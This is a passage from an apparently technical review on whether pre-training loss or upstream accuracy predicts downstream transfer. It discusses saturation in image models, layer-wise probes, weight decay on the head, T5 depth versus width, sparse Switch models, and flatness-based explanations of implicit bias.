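Downstream results differed by dataset. Accuracy levelled off early on colorectal histology (eight types of tissue texture) and UC Merced (aerial images of 21 kinds of land use). On Stanford Cars and Caltech101 (everyday objects), the benefit of upstream gains shrank gradually. With ImageNet as the downstream task, accuracy rose nearly linearly with upstream accuracy. Some datasets therefore show saturation even without the hull, but at least one important dataset hardly shows it. The paper's broader claim that saturation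 is typical relies more on the collected runs.

Neither the percentage scale nor the use of frozen features fully explains the flattening. It remained when the researchers replotted the collected results on the logit scale, and it appeared when they fine-tuned whole networks from the controlled runs on 1,000 images per task.

The controlled runs also showed that increasing model size, data or training time moved the models along the same curve. Increasing model size had the largest effect, but models with the same upstream accuracy had about the same downstream accuracy, however they reached it. Given upstream accuracy, knowing the model size, amount of data and training time did little to improve predictions of downstream accuracy. The predictions were least accurate for diabetic eye disease, the distance to vehicles in street scenes and cancer in lymph-node images.

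Changing other training settings moved models off the curve. For ImageNet, the controlled runs were in the middle of the cloud of collected models, so some models trained with other settings had better downstream accuracy at the same upstream accuracy. This fits the earlier results for ImageNet networks, where upstream accuracy correlated strongly with transfer accuracy when all the networks had the same training settings, but much more weakly across public checkpoints. Upstream accuracy seems to predict downstream accuracy well when models differ only in scale, even on tasks where further upstream gains improve downstream accuracy very little.

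### From 50% to 100% upstream accuracy

Upstream accuracy in the fitting experiments reached only about 50%. Abnar and colleagues fitted the law to models below 45% and checked it on models between 45% and 50%. Their saturation values extrapolate the law to 100% upstream accuracy, about 50 points beyond the data, but the check tested extrapolation over only five points.

Small differences in the fit can matter a lot over that distance. Compare the invented law from above with a second one, which has $k = 0.93$, $\alpha = 1.5$ and $e_{IR} = 0.06$:

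| Upstream accuracy | Downstream accuracy, first law | Downstream accuracy, second law |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 35.0% | 33.6% |
| 40% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 94.0% |

The two laws differ by at most 1.5 points within the range of the data, and scattered results could easily fit both. Yet one saturates at 80% and the other at 94%. The observation that some datasets stopped improving before 50% is much more reliable than any estimate of where the others would level off.

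An upstream accuracy of 100% is also probably impossible, because JFT's labels come from a partly automatic process and many are noisy, as Zhai and colleagues noted of a larger version of the dataset. The saturation law's definition ignores this limit for simplicity. If upstream error can't reach zero, the real downstream ceiling is somewhat lower than $1 - e_{IR}$.

Zhai and colleagues had already found a floor of a different kind, in a law for error as a function of compute $C$:

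$$E = a\,(C+d)^{-b} + c$$

The constant $c$ is the error that remains with unlimited compute, and $d$ reflects that even a model with almost no training gets some answers right. A plateau against compute can simply come from too little upstream data. One of their models stopped improving at 27% ImageNet error with 30 million pre-training images, but reached 19% with larger datasets. Such a shortage would normally hold back upstream accuracy as well, so the model would stop moving along the curve that relates the two accuracies. This is a good reason to plot downstream accuracy against upstream accuracy, where a flat stretch means that the upstream score improved and the downstream score did not.

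### The disagreement with the ImageNet study

Both papers plotted downstream scores against upstream scores, but the first found a nearly straight line on the logit scale and the second found a curve. Abnar and colleagues suspected that the earlier study had covered too small a range of accuracies, which is plausible. Its sixteen networks ranged from 71.6% to 80.8% upstream accuracy. On the first invented law, a straight line drawn between those accuracies stays within 0.2 points of the curve, a gap too small to detect with sixteen networks.

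They also objected to the logit scale, which treats accuracies near 0% and near 100% symmetrically and so spreads out the worst models while squeezing many of the others together. But that can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because their own results were still curved on that scale.

The studies also differed in other ways, and nobody has separated the effects of those differences from the effect of the range. The earlier one used an upstream dataset with 1,000 classes instead of about 20,000, trained its downstream classifiers on full datasets, and gave all the networks the same training settings. It also averaged over twelve datasets, which can hide a plateau on one or two of them. The two findings are compatible if transfer is close to linear over short ranges and levels off at different points for different tasks.

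### Probes on each layer

Abnar and colleagues examined the layers of image networks to explain why a network could keep improving at classifying photographs into 18,000 classes without improving on tissue samples. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, which are useful for almost any picture. Later layers respond to finer distinctions that are useful for the upstream task. If a downstream task doesn't need those distinctions, improving the later layers shouldn't help with it.

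To test this, the researchers froze a pre-trained network and trained a separate few-shot classifier on the features from each layer. For ImageNet, accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. For colorectal histology, layers 5 or 6 gave better results than the last layer before the head, so removing the upper part of the network would improve performance. UC Merced also did best with an earlier layer. Larger models had stopped helping on both of these datasets.

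The researchers overlaid the curves of accuracy by layer and accuracy by upstream score, and for each dataset the two had almost the same shape. This is suggestive, but the horizontal axes measure different things, and a visual match between two rising curves is weak evidence of a common cause. Probing the layers of one network also can't show whether the middle layers stop improving as networks get better. They might keep improving without the gains showing up at the last layer.

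The second possibility was right in at least one case. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) improved the training of a CLIP-style network step by step and measured object detection from its frozen layers after each change. The best layer kept improving and ended almost 10 points above the original recipe in mean average precision, the standard detection score. The last layer stopped improving after the first change, which was to raise the image resolution gradually during training, so anyone testing only that layer would have concluded that detection had saturated. Five of the later changes together added about two points to zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, so the network was still getting better at something close to its training task.

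Bolya and colleagues attributed this to the network's objective, which compares one vector for the whole image with a caption. The network seemed to need its last six layers to build this vector, and information about where things are became less accessible in those layers. Larger batches, and a different optimizer with a higher learning rate, help a network fit the objective, but neither improved the detection features, even in the best layer. Extra training on a larger model moved the useful features to the end of the network and led to a record detection score of 66.0 on COCO, a standard benchmark. This kind of saturation is more hopeful than a lack of useful features because a developer can address it without repeating the pre-training.

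Two studies from 2026 examined which images make the last layer a poor choice. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (*Layer by layer, module by module*, 2026) probed every layer of a Vision Transformer with 86 million parameters after pre-training on ImageNet-21K. The last layers were best or nearly so on pictures of flowers, but on noisy or blurred pictures accuracy peaked at an earlier layer and then fell. Earlier work had found the last layer best in most image models, but it had tested them only on ImageNet, which was part of their training data. When Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned the network on each downstream dataset, the last layer became the best on all of them. Fine-tuning evidently repurposes the upper layers, as it did in the comparison of loss functions.

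The paper attributed the decline to the difference between upstream and downstream images. However, it did not measure that difference directly. It ranked the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning, so some datasets that ranked as more different may simply have been harder.

The second study was much larger, with 15 image models and 18 datasets. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compared the usual probe, on the output of the last layer, with the best of all the places they tested. These included several points within each layer. For the 307-million-parameter versions of two model families, the results on three datasets were:

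| Dataset | DINOv2, usual | DINOv2, best | DINOv3, usual | DINOv3, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Aircraft | 70.3% | 76.8% | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| Quick sketches | 59.6% | 68.0% | 61.0% | 68.0% |

Across the datasets, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.87 with dataset difficulty. This correlation is partly built in, because the paper measured difficulty by the error of the usual probe, and a probe that already scores 99.6% can't gain more than 0.4 points. The researchers also picked the best place using the test results, which makes every gain somewhat too large.

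An experiment by Odonnat and colleagues avoids the worst of these problems. They trained classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions damaged by noise, blur, snow or changed contrast. As the damage got worse, the best layer moved towards the middle of the network. Room for improvement can't explain this shift, and the objects to recognize stayed the same. This is the clearest support for the idea that later layers depend more than earlier ones on the downstream images resembling the upstream ones.

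The position of the probe within a layer also mattered. Each transformer layer contains a small network that expands its features to a longer vector and then compresses them. Probing the expanded vector in the last layer beat the usual probe in 64% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. On average it recovered 42% of the possible gain, compared with 32% for choosing the best layer but probing at the usual position. Some of the information that seems missing from the end of a network is therefore still present a step earlier. However, a longer vector also gives a linear classifier more inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the features.

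The possible gains were smaller in model families with more pre-training. The best probe removed 15.7% of the errors for the older supervised transformers, which had seen the least data, and 7.6% for DINOv3, which had seen the most. Model size had no significant effect. As noted in the paper, the families also differ in their data and objectives. Still, the trend is some reason to doubt that more pre-training necessarily makes the last layer worse for other tasks. Broader data may leave fewer downstream tasks unfamiliar.

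### Weight decay and learning rate in the final layer

If downstream accuracy falls as upstream accuracy rises, the better upstream model becomes the worse choice, whereas a plateau only wastes compute. Zhai and colleagues first reported that stronger weight decay on the head can cause such a reversal. They trained Vision Transformers on JFT-300M with separate weight decay for the head and the rest of the network, and tested them on ImageNet with five examples per class.

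They had no full explanation but guessed that the penalty leaves a wider margin between classes in the features. Support vector machines use the same principle, placing the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. A new classifier trained on five examples will often put its boundary slightly in the wrong place, but with a wide margin it can still get most answers right.

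Abnar and colleagues repeated the experiment on 25 downstream datasets, with weight decay in the rest of the network fixed at 0.01. Increasing weight decay on the head first improved upstream accuracy and then reduced it. Downstream accuracy usually peaked at a higher weight decay, so over some range it rose while upstream accuracy fell. The best value depended on the dataset and the number of examples. The effect was largest with one example per class, and doubling the training time from 7 to 14 passes didn't remove it.

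Lowering the head's learning rate had a similar effect, as Geoffrey Hinton had pointed out to the researchers. As upstream accuracy fell, accuracy on several downstream datasets stayed the same or improved.

The paper's explanation is that both changes push information out of the head and into the layers below, which would help transfer because developers discard the head and keep those layers. It cites two measurements as evidence. The first is the norm of each layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). As the penalty on the head increased, the head's norm fell and the total norm of the layers below it rose, mostly in the upper layers. The second is the margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class). The margin shrank at the head, while a normalized version of it grew at the layer just below.

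The margin results agree with the guess by Zhai and colleagues. Neither the margins nor the norms measure information directly, and the norms are weaker evidence because they can change even if no information has moved. The head multiplies the features by its weights to produce the scores, so halving all its weights and doubling the features would leave every score unchanged, apart from any constant terms. If training pushes the head's weights to be small, the features will probably grow to compensate.

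The downstream data fit the explanation better. The margin increased with the penalty on ImageNet, which benefited from upstream gains for longest, but did not change on Caltech101 or Stanford Cars. The best penalty was also stronger for tasks whose accuracy closely followed upstream accuracy across models. That makes sense if the head contains knowledge that helps only with similar tasks.

Fine-tuning did not remove the effect, at least with little downstream data. In the most extreme comparison, the researchers pre-trained one network with no weight decay on the head and another with a weight decay of 5.0, then fine-tuned both on 1,000 images per task:

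| Downstream task | No weight decay on head | Weight decay of 5.0 on head |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 51% | 79% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 42% | 65% |
| Textures | 66% | 72% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 74% | 72% |
| House numbers | 72% | 60% |
| Position of a simple shape | 68% | 56% |
| Number of objects in a scene | 72% | 42% |

Average accuracy over all 19 tasks fell only from 69% to 68%, but accuracy rose by 28 points on one task and fell by 30 on another. A developer looking only at the average would have missed almost all of these changes. Of the eight tasks about scene structure, such as positions, distances and counts, accuracy fell on seven and rose on none.

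Classes shared between the upstream and downstream datasets may matter here too. Kornblith and colleagues suggested them as the reason a stronger penalty on the head had the opposite effect in their ImageNet experiments. A dataset with many thousands of classes is more likely to include those of a downstream task, but the overlap can be large even with 1,000 classes. In their tests, an ImageNet classifier got 71.2% right on Oxford-IIIT Pets with no new training.

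The fine-tuning results broadly fit this explanation. JFT very probably has classes for most everyday objects and scenes, so grouping its images more tightly should help with CIFAR-100 and SUN397. Its classes are unlikely to depend on how many objects an image contains, and a network that learned to ignore such differences would be a poor starting point for counting. House numbers are a less clear case. Neither paper measured how many classes JFT shares with the downstream datasets, and outsiders can't easily check because JFT is private.

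## Transformers of different shapes fine-tuned on language tasks

Developers of language models have to choose a model's shape as well as its size, because the same number of parameters can go into many narrow layers or a few wide ones. Kaplan and colleagues had found that shape hardly affected the loss. *Scale Efficiently* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) examined whether shape affects performance after fine-tuning.

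They pre-trained and fine-tuned more than 200 versions of T5, a Google language model, with between 5 million and 30 billion parameters. T5 has two stacks of layers, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. In pre-training, it fills in missing stretches of text from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, so its loss measures how well it predicts the missing tokens. Every model trained for the same number of steps. The 17 downstream tasks came from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of English comprehension tests, and from SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages.

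The upstream results agreed with those of Kaplan and colleagues. Across over a dozen models that differed mainly in depth, the loss closely followed the number of parameters. This relationship largely disappeared for SuperGLUE scores.

### Twelve wide layers against thirty-two narrower ones

Their main example pairs NL12-XXL, the very wide T5-XXL cut from 24 layers per stack to 12, with NL32-XL, the narrower T5-XL extended from 24 to 32.

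| | NL12-XXL | NL32-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in each stack | 12 | 32 |
| Width of the feed-forward part | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 32 |
| Parameters | about 5.7 billion (from its dimensions) | 3.8 billion |
| Pre-training loss | between 1.43 and 1.50 (estimate) | 1.50 |
| GLUE | 85.1 | 86.9 |
| SuperGLUE | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| SQuAD | 88.1 | 89.5 |

NL12-XXL had better perplexity but scored worse on all three benchmarks. Its upstream lead was probably small and is unlikely to have exceeded 0.07 nats, since the full T5-XXL, with twice as many layers, reached a loss of 1.43.

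The same paper lists deeper alternatives to four standard T5 sizes. The last column averages the three benchmarks.

| Standard model → deeper alternative | Parameters | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → Small with 24 layers | 223M → 193M | 1.752 → 1.783 | 79.2 → 79.9 |
| Large → Base with 36 layers | 738M → 621M | 1.605 → 1.626 | 82.9 → 82.9 |
| XL → Large with 36 layers | 2.9B → 1.1B | 1.487 → 1.564 | 84.4 → 85.3 |
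| XXL → XL with 32 layers | 11.3B → 3.8B | 1.430 → 1.500 | 85.2 → 85.4 |

In every pair, the deeper model is smaller and has a higher loss, but its average score is at least as good. Tay and colleagues therefore recommended adding layers before adding width, up to about 32 to 36 layers, where the benefit runs out. Deep models are harder to speed up, however, because each layer must run after the one before it, whereas many chips can share the work of a wide layer. The researchers also picked these models for their efficiency from a much larger set, so the table exaggerates how often a deeper model with a higher loss does better.

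### Near neighbours and wide ranges

Tay and colleagues questioned the usefulness of loss only for choosing between models of similar size. They accepted that a very large model, even one with a poorly chosen shape, will nearly always beat a tiny one.

The paper lists 14 efficient models and standard counterparts, with 50 million to 11.3 billion parameters. Across all 14, the rank correlation between better loss and a higher SuperGLUE score is about 0.90. Among the four with the lowest losses, which lie within 0.14 nats of one another, it is −0.6. Four models are too few for a reliable correlation, but a developer who picked the one with the lowest loss would have got the third-best SuperGLUE score.

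Some of these differences may be noise. Three of SuperGLUE's eight tasks have about 100 validation questions or fewer, which gives the average a standard error of somewhat under one point. The listed versions of T5-Small with 20 and 22 layers have the same loss, but the deeper one scored 1.2 points higher on SuperGLUE and 0.7 points lower on GLUE, which looks like noise. Given this much variation, the 3.4-point gap between NL12-XXL and NL32-XL is probably real, but most of the gaps in the table of alternatives could be due to chance.

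Results on 12 other language tasks slightly favour the deeper shape. The 24-layer Small model beat the standard Base model on seven, tied on four and lost on one. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would happen about 7% of the time. Among image models, a deeper Vision Transformer with 87 million parameters in 24 narrow layers scored 59.7% on ten-shot ImageNet, compared with 58.9% for a wider one with 102 million.

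### Equal losses from different architectures

In Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, the gaps are far too large to be noise. This time the researchers changed how the network processes text, comparing ten architectures with the same pre-training data and number of steps. Three of the models reached the same loss:

| Model | Parameters | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
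|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer, Large | 738M | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer, XL | 2.9B | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer, XL | 2.9B | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

The Funnel Transformer shortens the sequence as it passes through the encoder. The MLP-Mixer, adapted here from images to text, has no attention in its encoder. On SuperGLUE, the Funnel Transformer scored 10 points and the MLP-Mixer 19 points below a standard Transformer a quarter of their size.

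ALBERT saves parameters by using the same weights in every layer. As the researchers enlarged it from Small to Large, its loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20, but its SuperGLUE score fell from 62.0 to 54.1 and its SQuAD score from 77.1 to 27.3. Their version also shared weights between the encoder and the decoder, which they thought might partly explain the drops.

They attribute the weak results of some architectures to a mismatch with the tasks. Many SuperGLUE tasks require a model to compare two texts, such as a passage and a question. T5 puts both into the encoder, where attention can connect any word in one with any word in the other. Convolutions combine words that are close together, which makes this comparison harder. Filling a short gap in a web page presumably depends more on nearby words, so this weakness would show less in the loss. The results for convolutional models fit this explanation.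 One with 2.3 billion parameters had the same loss as the standard Base model, 1.75, but scored 64.1 on SuperGLUE, compared with 74.0 for the Base model. These are unusual architectures, though, and other studies have found that architecture barely changes the relation between loss and task results.

The 2022 results also weaken the earlier evidence about shape. The standard T5 models have the same sizes and, after rounding, the same losses in both studies, but their SuperGLUE scores are 2.3 to 4.2 points higher in the later one. T5-XL rose from 78.0 to 81.5, above NL32-XL's 2021 score of 79.9. Scores rose on all three benchmarks for all four sizes that appear in both studies, so the cause is more likely a change in fine-tuning or scoring than chance. Comparisons within one study avoid this problem only if its fine-tuning procedure suits deep and wide models equally well.

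Single runs can also go wrong. A Transformer with a modified feed-forward part scored 74.5, 74.3 and 82.9 on SuperGLUE at its Base, Large and XL sizes, while its loss fell steadily. The Large score is about four points below the midpoint of the other two. If one unlucky run can lower a score that much, the 3.4-point gap between NL12-XXL and NL32-XL is less certain than it would seem from the number of test questions alone.

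### Sparse models with extra parameters

Most models use all their parameters for every token. The models in *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) instead have many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to one of them. Adding experts adds parameters without adding much computation. It lowered the loss considerably, but the benefit did not fully carry over to SuperGLUE.

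| Model | Parameters | Computation per sequence (operations) | Layers | Loss after 500,000 steps | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 0.7B | 425 billion | 24 | 1.350 | 82.7 |
| Switch-Base | 7B | 124 billion | 12 | 1.306 | 79.5 |
| T5-XXL | 11B | 6.3 trillion | 24 | 1.095 | 89.3 |
| Switch-XXL | 395B | 6.3 trillion | 24 | 1.008 | 87.5 |

(The first two SuperGLUE scores are from the validation set and the last two from the test set.)

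Fedus and colleagues drew attention to the last two rows, where the sparse model has the better loss and the worse score. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the T5-XXL that scored 89.3 had trained on about twice as much text as Switch-XXL. The extra training would also have lowered its loss. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 steps had lowered it by 0.052, and if another doubling did the same, T5-XXL would have reached about 1.04, still higher than Switch-XXL's loss. So the reversal is probably real, but smaller than it appears in the table.

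In the first two rows, which compare smaller models trained for equally long, Switch-Base had a lower loss than T5-Large but scored 3.2 points less on SuperGLUE and 5.8 points less on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The smaller sparse models' upstream gains did transfer when they were compared with dense models that used the same computation. Switch-Base beat T5-Base by 4.4 points on SuperGLUE, and Switch-Large beat T5-Large by 2.0.

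On factual questions, however, Switch-XXL did better than T5-XXL, scoring 47.5 to 42.9 on TriviaQA, where the model must answer from memory. At the same perplexity, sparse models tended to do better than dense ones on this test, but the largest sparse models did worse on SuperGLUE. This may be because extra parameters help a model store facts, which lowers the loss and helps with trivia, while reasoning tasks also depend on how much computation the model performs for each token.

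Switch-XXL used as much computation per sequence as T5-XXL and had the same number of layers, so a lack of computation can't explain its result. The problem may lie in fine-tuning. Sparse models have many more parameters than dense models that use the same computation, so they can overfit a small downstream dataset more easily. Fedus and colleagues reduced this overfitting by applying much stronger dropout inside the experts, but they described fine-tuning such models as very complicated and did not determine the cause.

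### Deep and wide models tested without fine-tuning

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) avoids the difficulties of fine-tuning by testing two language models directly after pre-training, with at most 25 examples in the prompt. Both are decoder-only models, which predict the next token, and each has about 3 billion parameters. The deep one has 256 layers with a width of 1,024, and the wide one has 64 layers with a width of 2,048. (The paper gives the depths as 512 and 128 because it counts the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately.) Chen and Wei trained each model on 250 billion tokens of the same private data.

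The wide model had a clearly lower training loss, but its average score was no better:

| Test | Deep and narrow | Wide and shallow |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM-8K) | 38.1 | 35.3 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 52.9 | 51.5 |
| Exam questions in Chinese (C-Eval) | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| Likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag) | 64.9 | 65.9 |
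| What a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 63.5 | 65.5 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 52.3 | 52.2 |

The averages are effectively tied, and the wide model scored higher on eight of the 14 tests. These included LAMBADA and HellaSwag, which are close to the pre-training task, so part of its upstream lead carried over. The deep model made up for this mainly on exams and mathematics. Some individual differences mean little. For example, the deep model's 1.2-point lead on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, amounts to two problems.

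The learning rate had a larger effect than the shape. The deep model was trained with a peak rate of 0.006 and the wide one with 0.003. At 0.003 the deep model averaged 49.4, almost three points below the wide one, so the downstream ranking would have matched the ranking by loss. Chen and Wei reported three learning rates for the deep model but only one for the wide model, so a better-tuned wide model might have beaten the deep one.

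The same paper has a second example, which differences in depth can't explain because both models have 256 layers. One model uses the paper's new design, Keel, which changes how each layer combines its output with its input to make very deep networks easier to train. At a peak learning rate of 0.0015, Keel had a slightly higher training loss than the standard design but a higher average score (50.5 versus 49.5).

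### Depth as an explanation

Depth may matter more downstream than upstream because each layer works on the previous layer's output, so the number of layers limits how many successive steps a model can take before it produces a token. Width lets it do more within each step. Most tokens in web text may need few steps, so extra depth could help a lot with a mathematics problem but hardly change the average loss. The deep model's lead on GSM-8K fits this explanation, as does the weak result of the 12-layer Switch-Base against the 24-layer T5-Large, although those two models also used different amounts of computation.

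Very small models show the opposite pattern. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Language*, Deshpande, Pechi and colleagues (2023) trained encoders, most with 1 to 20 million parameters, to fill in missing words. Going from four layers to eight improved perplexity from 5.28 to 4.80 but lowered the average GLUE score from 60.7 to 56.3. When they fine-tuned the same two architectures from random weights, the eight-layer one again scored lower, at 40.2 compared with 47.2. The extra layers therefore seem to have made fine-tuning harder, regardless of their effect on pretraining.

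### Filtering the downstream vocabulary

Deshpande and colleagues also showed how much a correlation between perplexity and downstream scores can depend on the choice of downstream examples. They simplified the pre-training text so that tiny models could learn something useful from it. They made a list of 21,000 words from transcripts of adults talking to children, then kept only sentences and longer passages from web pages, books and Wikipedia that contained no other words. They fine-tuned and tested the models on the full version of GLUE and on a version with only the examples that passed the same vocabulary filter.

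On the full datasets, the rank correlation between perplexity and the average GLUE score was −0.17, which was not significant (p = 0.28). On the filtered datasets it was −0.67. (A negative value here means that the two measures agree.)

The correlation is probably stronger on the filtered version of GLUE because the full version contains many words that were absent from the models' pre-training data. Perplexity on simple text doesn't measure how well a model handles those words, so a model could improve upstream without improving on a large part of the downstream test. Reduced benchmark noise is a less likely explanation. The filter did not select more reliable questions, and it left smaller datasets, which normally give noisier scores and so should have weakened the correlation.

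## Language models with equal pre-training loss but unequal transfer

Tay and colleagues found that language models with very different architectures can have equal pre-training loss but differ in downstream performance. Liu and colleagues produced such differences between models with the same architecture by changing only the training. They attributed them to *implicit bias*, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others when many have the same loss.

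### Artificial text with a known lowest loss

Two models trained on real text can have the same loss for different reasons. One might predict names better and the other punctuation, in which case a downstream difference would be no surprise. Liu and colleagues ruled this out by using artificial text, for which they could calculate the true probability of every token. It came from three sources:

- A probabilistic grammar builds each sentence as a tree by applying rules at random.
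- A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states, each of which produces tokens with its own probabilities.
- OPT, a family of language models from Meta, supplied more realistic text. The researchers used the version with 125 million parameters and limited it to its 2,000 most frequent tokens.

The new models learned to fill in one missing token per sentence. If $p$ is the true distribution of that token and $p_\theta$ the model's prediction, the loss has two parts:

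$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)\big]$$

The first part of the loss is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the token is even given the true probabilities. This is the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 nats for the grammar, 3.758 for the hidden Markov model and 1.865 for OPT. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from wrong probabilities. It is zero only for a model whose probabilities are all correct, so all models with the lowest possible loss make the same predictions. Any downstream difference between them must come from their internal features.

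The downstream tasks for the grammar were to identify the symbol at the root of the subtree covering the first 32, 16 or 8 tokens (tasks A, B and C). The tasks for the hidden Markov model were to identify the sixth or tenth hidden state. These tasks used the same kind of sentences as pre-training, so unfamiliar text can't explain the gaps. The OPT models were tested on two natural-language tasks from GLUE.

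### Longer training, larger models and sabotage

The first way to produce a gap in downstream accuracy was to keep training after the pre-training loss had levelled off. Accuracy rose by a further 1.6 points in one run on the grammar and 4.0 points in one run on the hidden Markov model.

Larger models also did better at the same pre-training loss. With linear probes, the gains were 6.9 points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on OPT's text. A larger model can reproduce a smaller one exactly, by duplicating the smaller model's weights and adding layers that change nothing. Training could therefore have produced the same features in both models, but the larger model learned better features.

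The third way was deliberate sabotage. During pre-training, the researchers repeatedly fitted a linear classifier to some labelled downstream examples and changed the network to make that classifier fail on others. They kept minimizing the pre-training loss as well. For models with 235 million parameters, the results on the grammar were:

| Features | Pre-training loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
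| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The sabotaged model did worse on task B than a normally trained model with 9 million parameters. Nobody would train a useful model this way, so the result proves only that a large gap is possible. The gaps from longer training and larger models matter more in practice.

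### A lookup table with perfect loss

The lookup table in the last row is a hypothetical model that stores the true probabilities for every missing token and uses them as its features. It needed no training because the researchers could calculate the probabilities for each downstream sentence directly. They then fitted a linear classifier to these probabilities. A large enough transformer could implement the table and would have the lowest possible pre-training loss, but the table scored 9.5 points below the normally trained model on task B.

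The lookup table reaches the minimum possible pre-training loss but has the worst features of the three models. The small excess losses of the two trained models, 0.008 and 0.010 nats, therefore probably don't explain the differences in downstream performance.

Earlier theoretical work explained the success of language models by assuming that a linear classifier could solve downstream tasks from the true token probabilities. On this grammar, features from a trained network worked better than these probabilities. To predict a missing token, a network probably has to work out something about the sentence's tree, and it may represent this in a form that a linear classifier can use. The final probabilities also depend on the tree, but in a more complicated way. A more powerful classifier might extract more information from the lookup table, so the result concerns how easily a classifier can use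 the information, not whether the information is present.

### Flatness and the Hessian trace

Liu and colleagues looked for a property that would distinguish good solutions from bad ones at the same loss, and proposed flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to its weights hardly raise the loss. They measured this with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its trace is the sum of its diagonal entries. If someone adds independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight at a minimum, the loss rises on average by about

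$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

so a smaller trace means a flatter solution.

A toy model with two weights and the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ has zero loss whenever the weights multiply to 1. At these points, the trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, is $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. It is 4 when both weights are 1, and about 32 when they are 4 and 0.25. The second solution is about eight times sharper, even though a model that multiplies its input by both weights would give the same output with either pair. Flatness therefore can't guarantee anything about transfer without further assumptions about the network.

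### Why gradient noise leads to flatter solutions

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient of the loss from a small batch of examples at each step. When an image classifier has fitted its training set perfectly, every example's gradient is close to zero and training nearly stops. In a language model, even when the predicted probabilities are perfect, the next token is partly random, so each example still moves the weights a little, although these changes average to zero.

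This noise has a special structure. At the loss floor, its covariance is equal to the Hessian. A model of a coin with a single weight $\theta$ shows why. Suppose it predicts heads with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and this is correct. The gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)$ after heads and $p$ after tails, so its variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The second derivative of the loss is also $p(1-p)$. The same identity holds for any model whose probabilities are exactly right.

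The noise is therefore strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. It keeps knocking the weights off the floor of the valley formed by the equally good solutions. Where the valley widens, its sides are lower, so the downhill direction on the sides points slightly towards the wider part as well as back to the floor. Over many steps this adds up to a drift along the floor:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{4B}\,\nabla_{\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[\nabla^2 L(\theta)\big]$$

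Here $\Gamma$ is the set of solutions with the lowest loss, $\nabla_\Gamma$ is the gradient along that set, and $B$ is the batch size. The drift lowers the trace without raising the loss. One unit of $t$ corresponds to $1/\eta^2$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, so halving the learning rate quadruples the number of steps needed for the same drift.

Liu and colleagues proved this for plain SGD in the limit of a very small learning rate, assuming that training starts exactly at the minimum loss and that the best solutions form a smooth, connected surface. They trained most of their models with AdamW but used SGD in the runs that tested the drift. In those runs, the trace fell and downstream accuracy rose after the loss had levelled off.

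The other comparisons also linked a smaller trace to better transfer. On task C, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.01 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.34 and 50.2% for the sabotaged one. Across model sizes on the grammar, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. The researchers compared traces across sizes by treating each small model as a special case of the largest architecture, so that all the traces referred to the same set of weights.

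None of these experiments changed only flatness. Sabotage lowers downstream accuracy by design, and a larger model or longer training could improve the features for reasons unrelated to flatness.

### Counting brackets or memorizing them

To show that flatness can determine transfer, Liu and colleagues analysed a much simpler language mathematically. Its sentences consist of equal numbers of left and right brackets in any order. In pre-training, a small transformer has to fill in one missing bracket. For example, "( _ ) )" has one left bracket and two right ones, so the missing one must be a left bracket.

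The downstream task uses strings in which each bracket is chosen by a coin toss. The model must output the number of right brackets minus the number of left brackets, which is −4 for "( ( ( (". A model that has learned to count should be able to do this easily.

A model can get a perfect pre-training score in many ways. One is to use two neurons, one measuring any surplus of right brackets and the other any surplus of left brackets. Subtracting the second from the first gives the right answer for any string, even though the surplus in pre-training is always one. Another is to use many neurons with random weights and choose output weights that give the right answer for every pre-training sentence. This amounts to memorizing the sentences, and the random features have no particular connection with counting.

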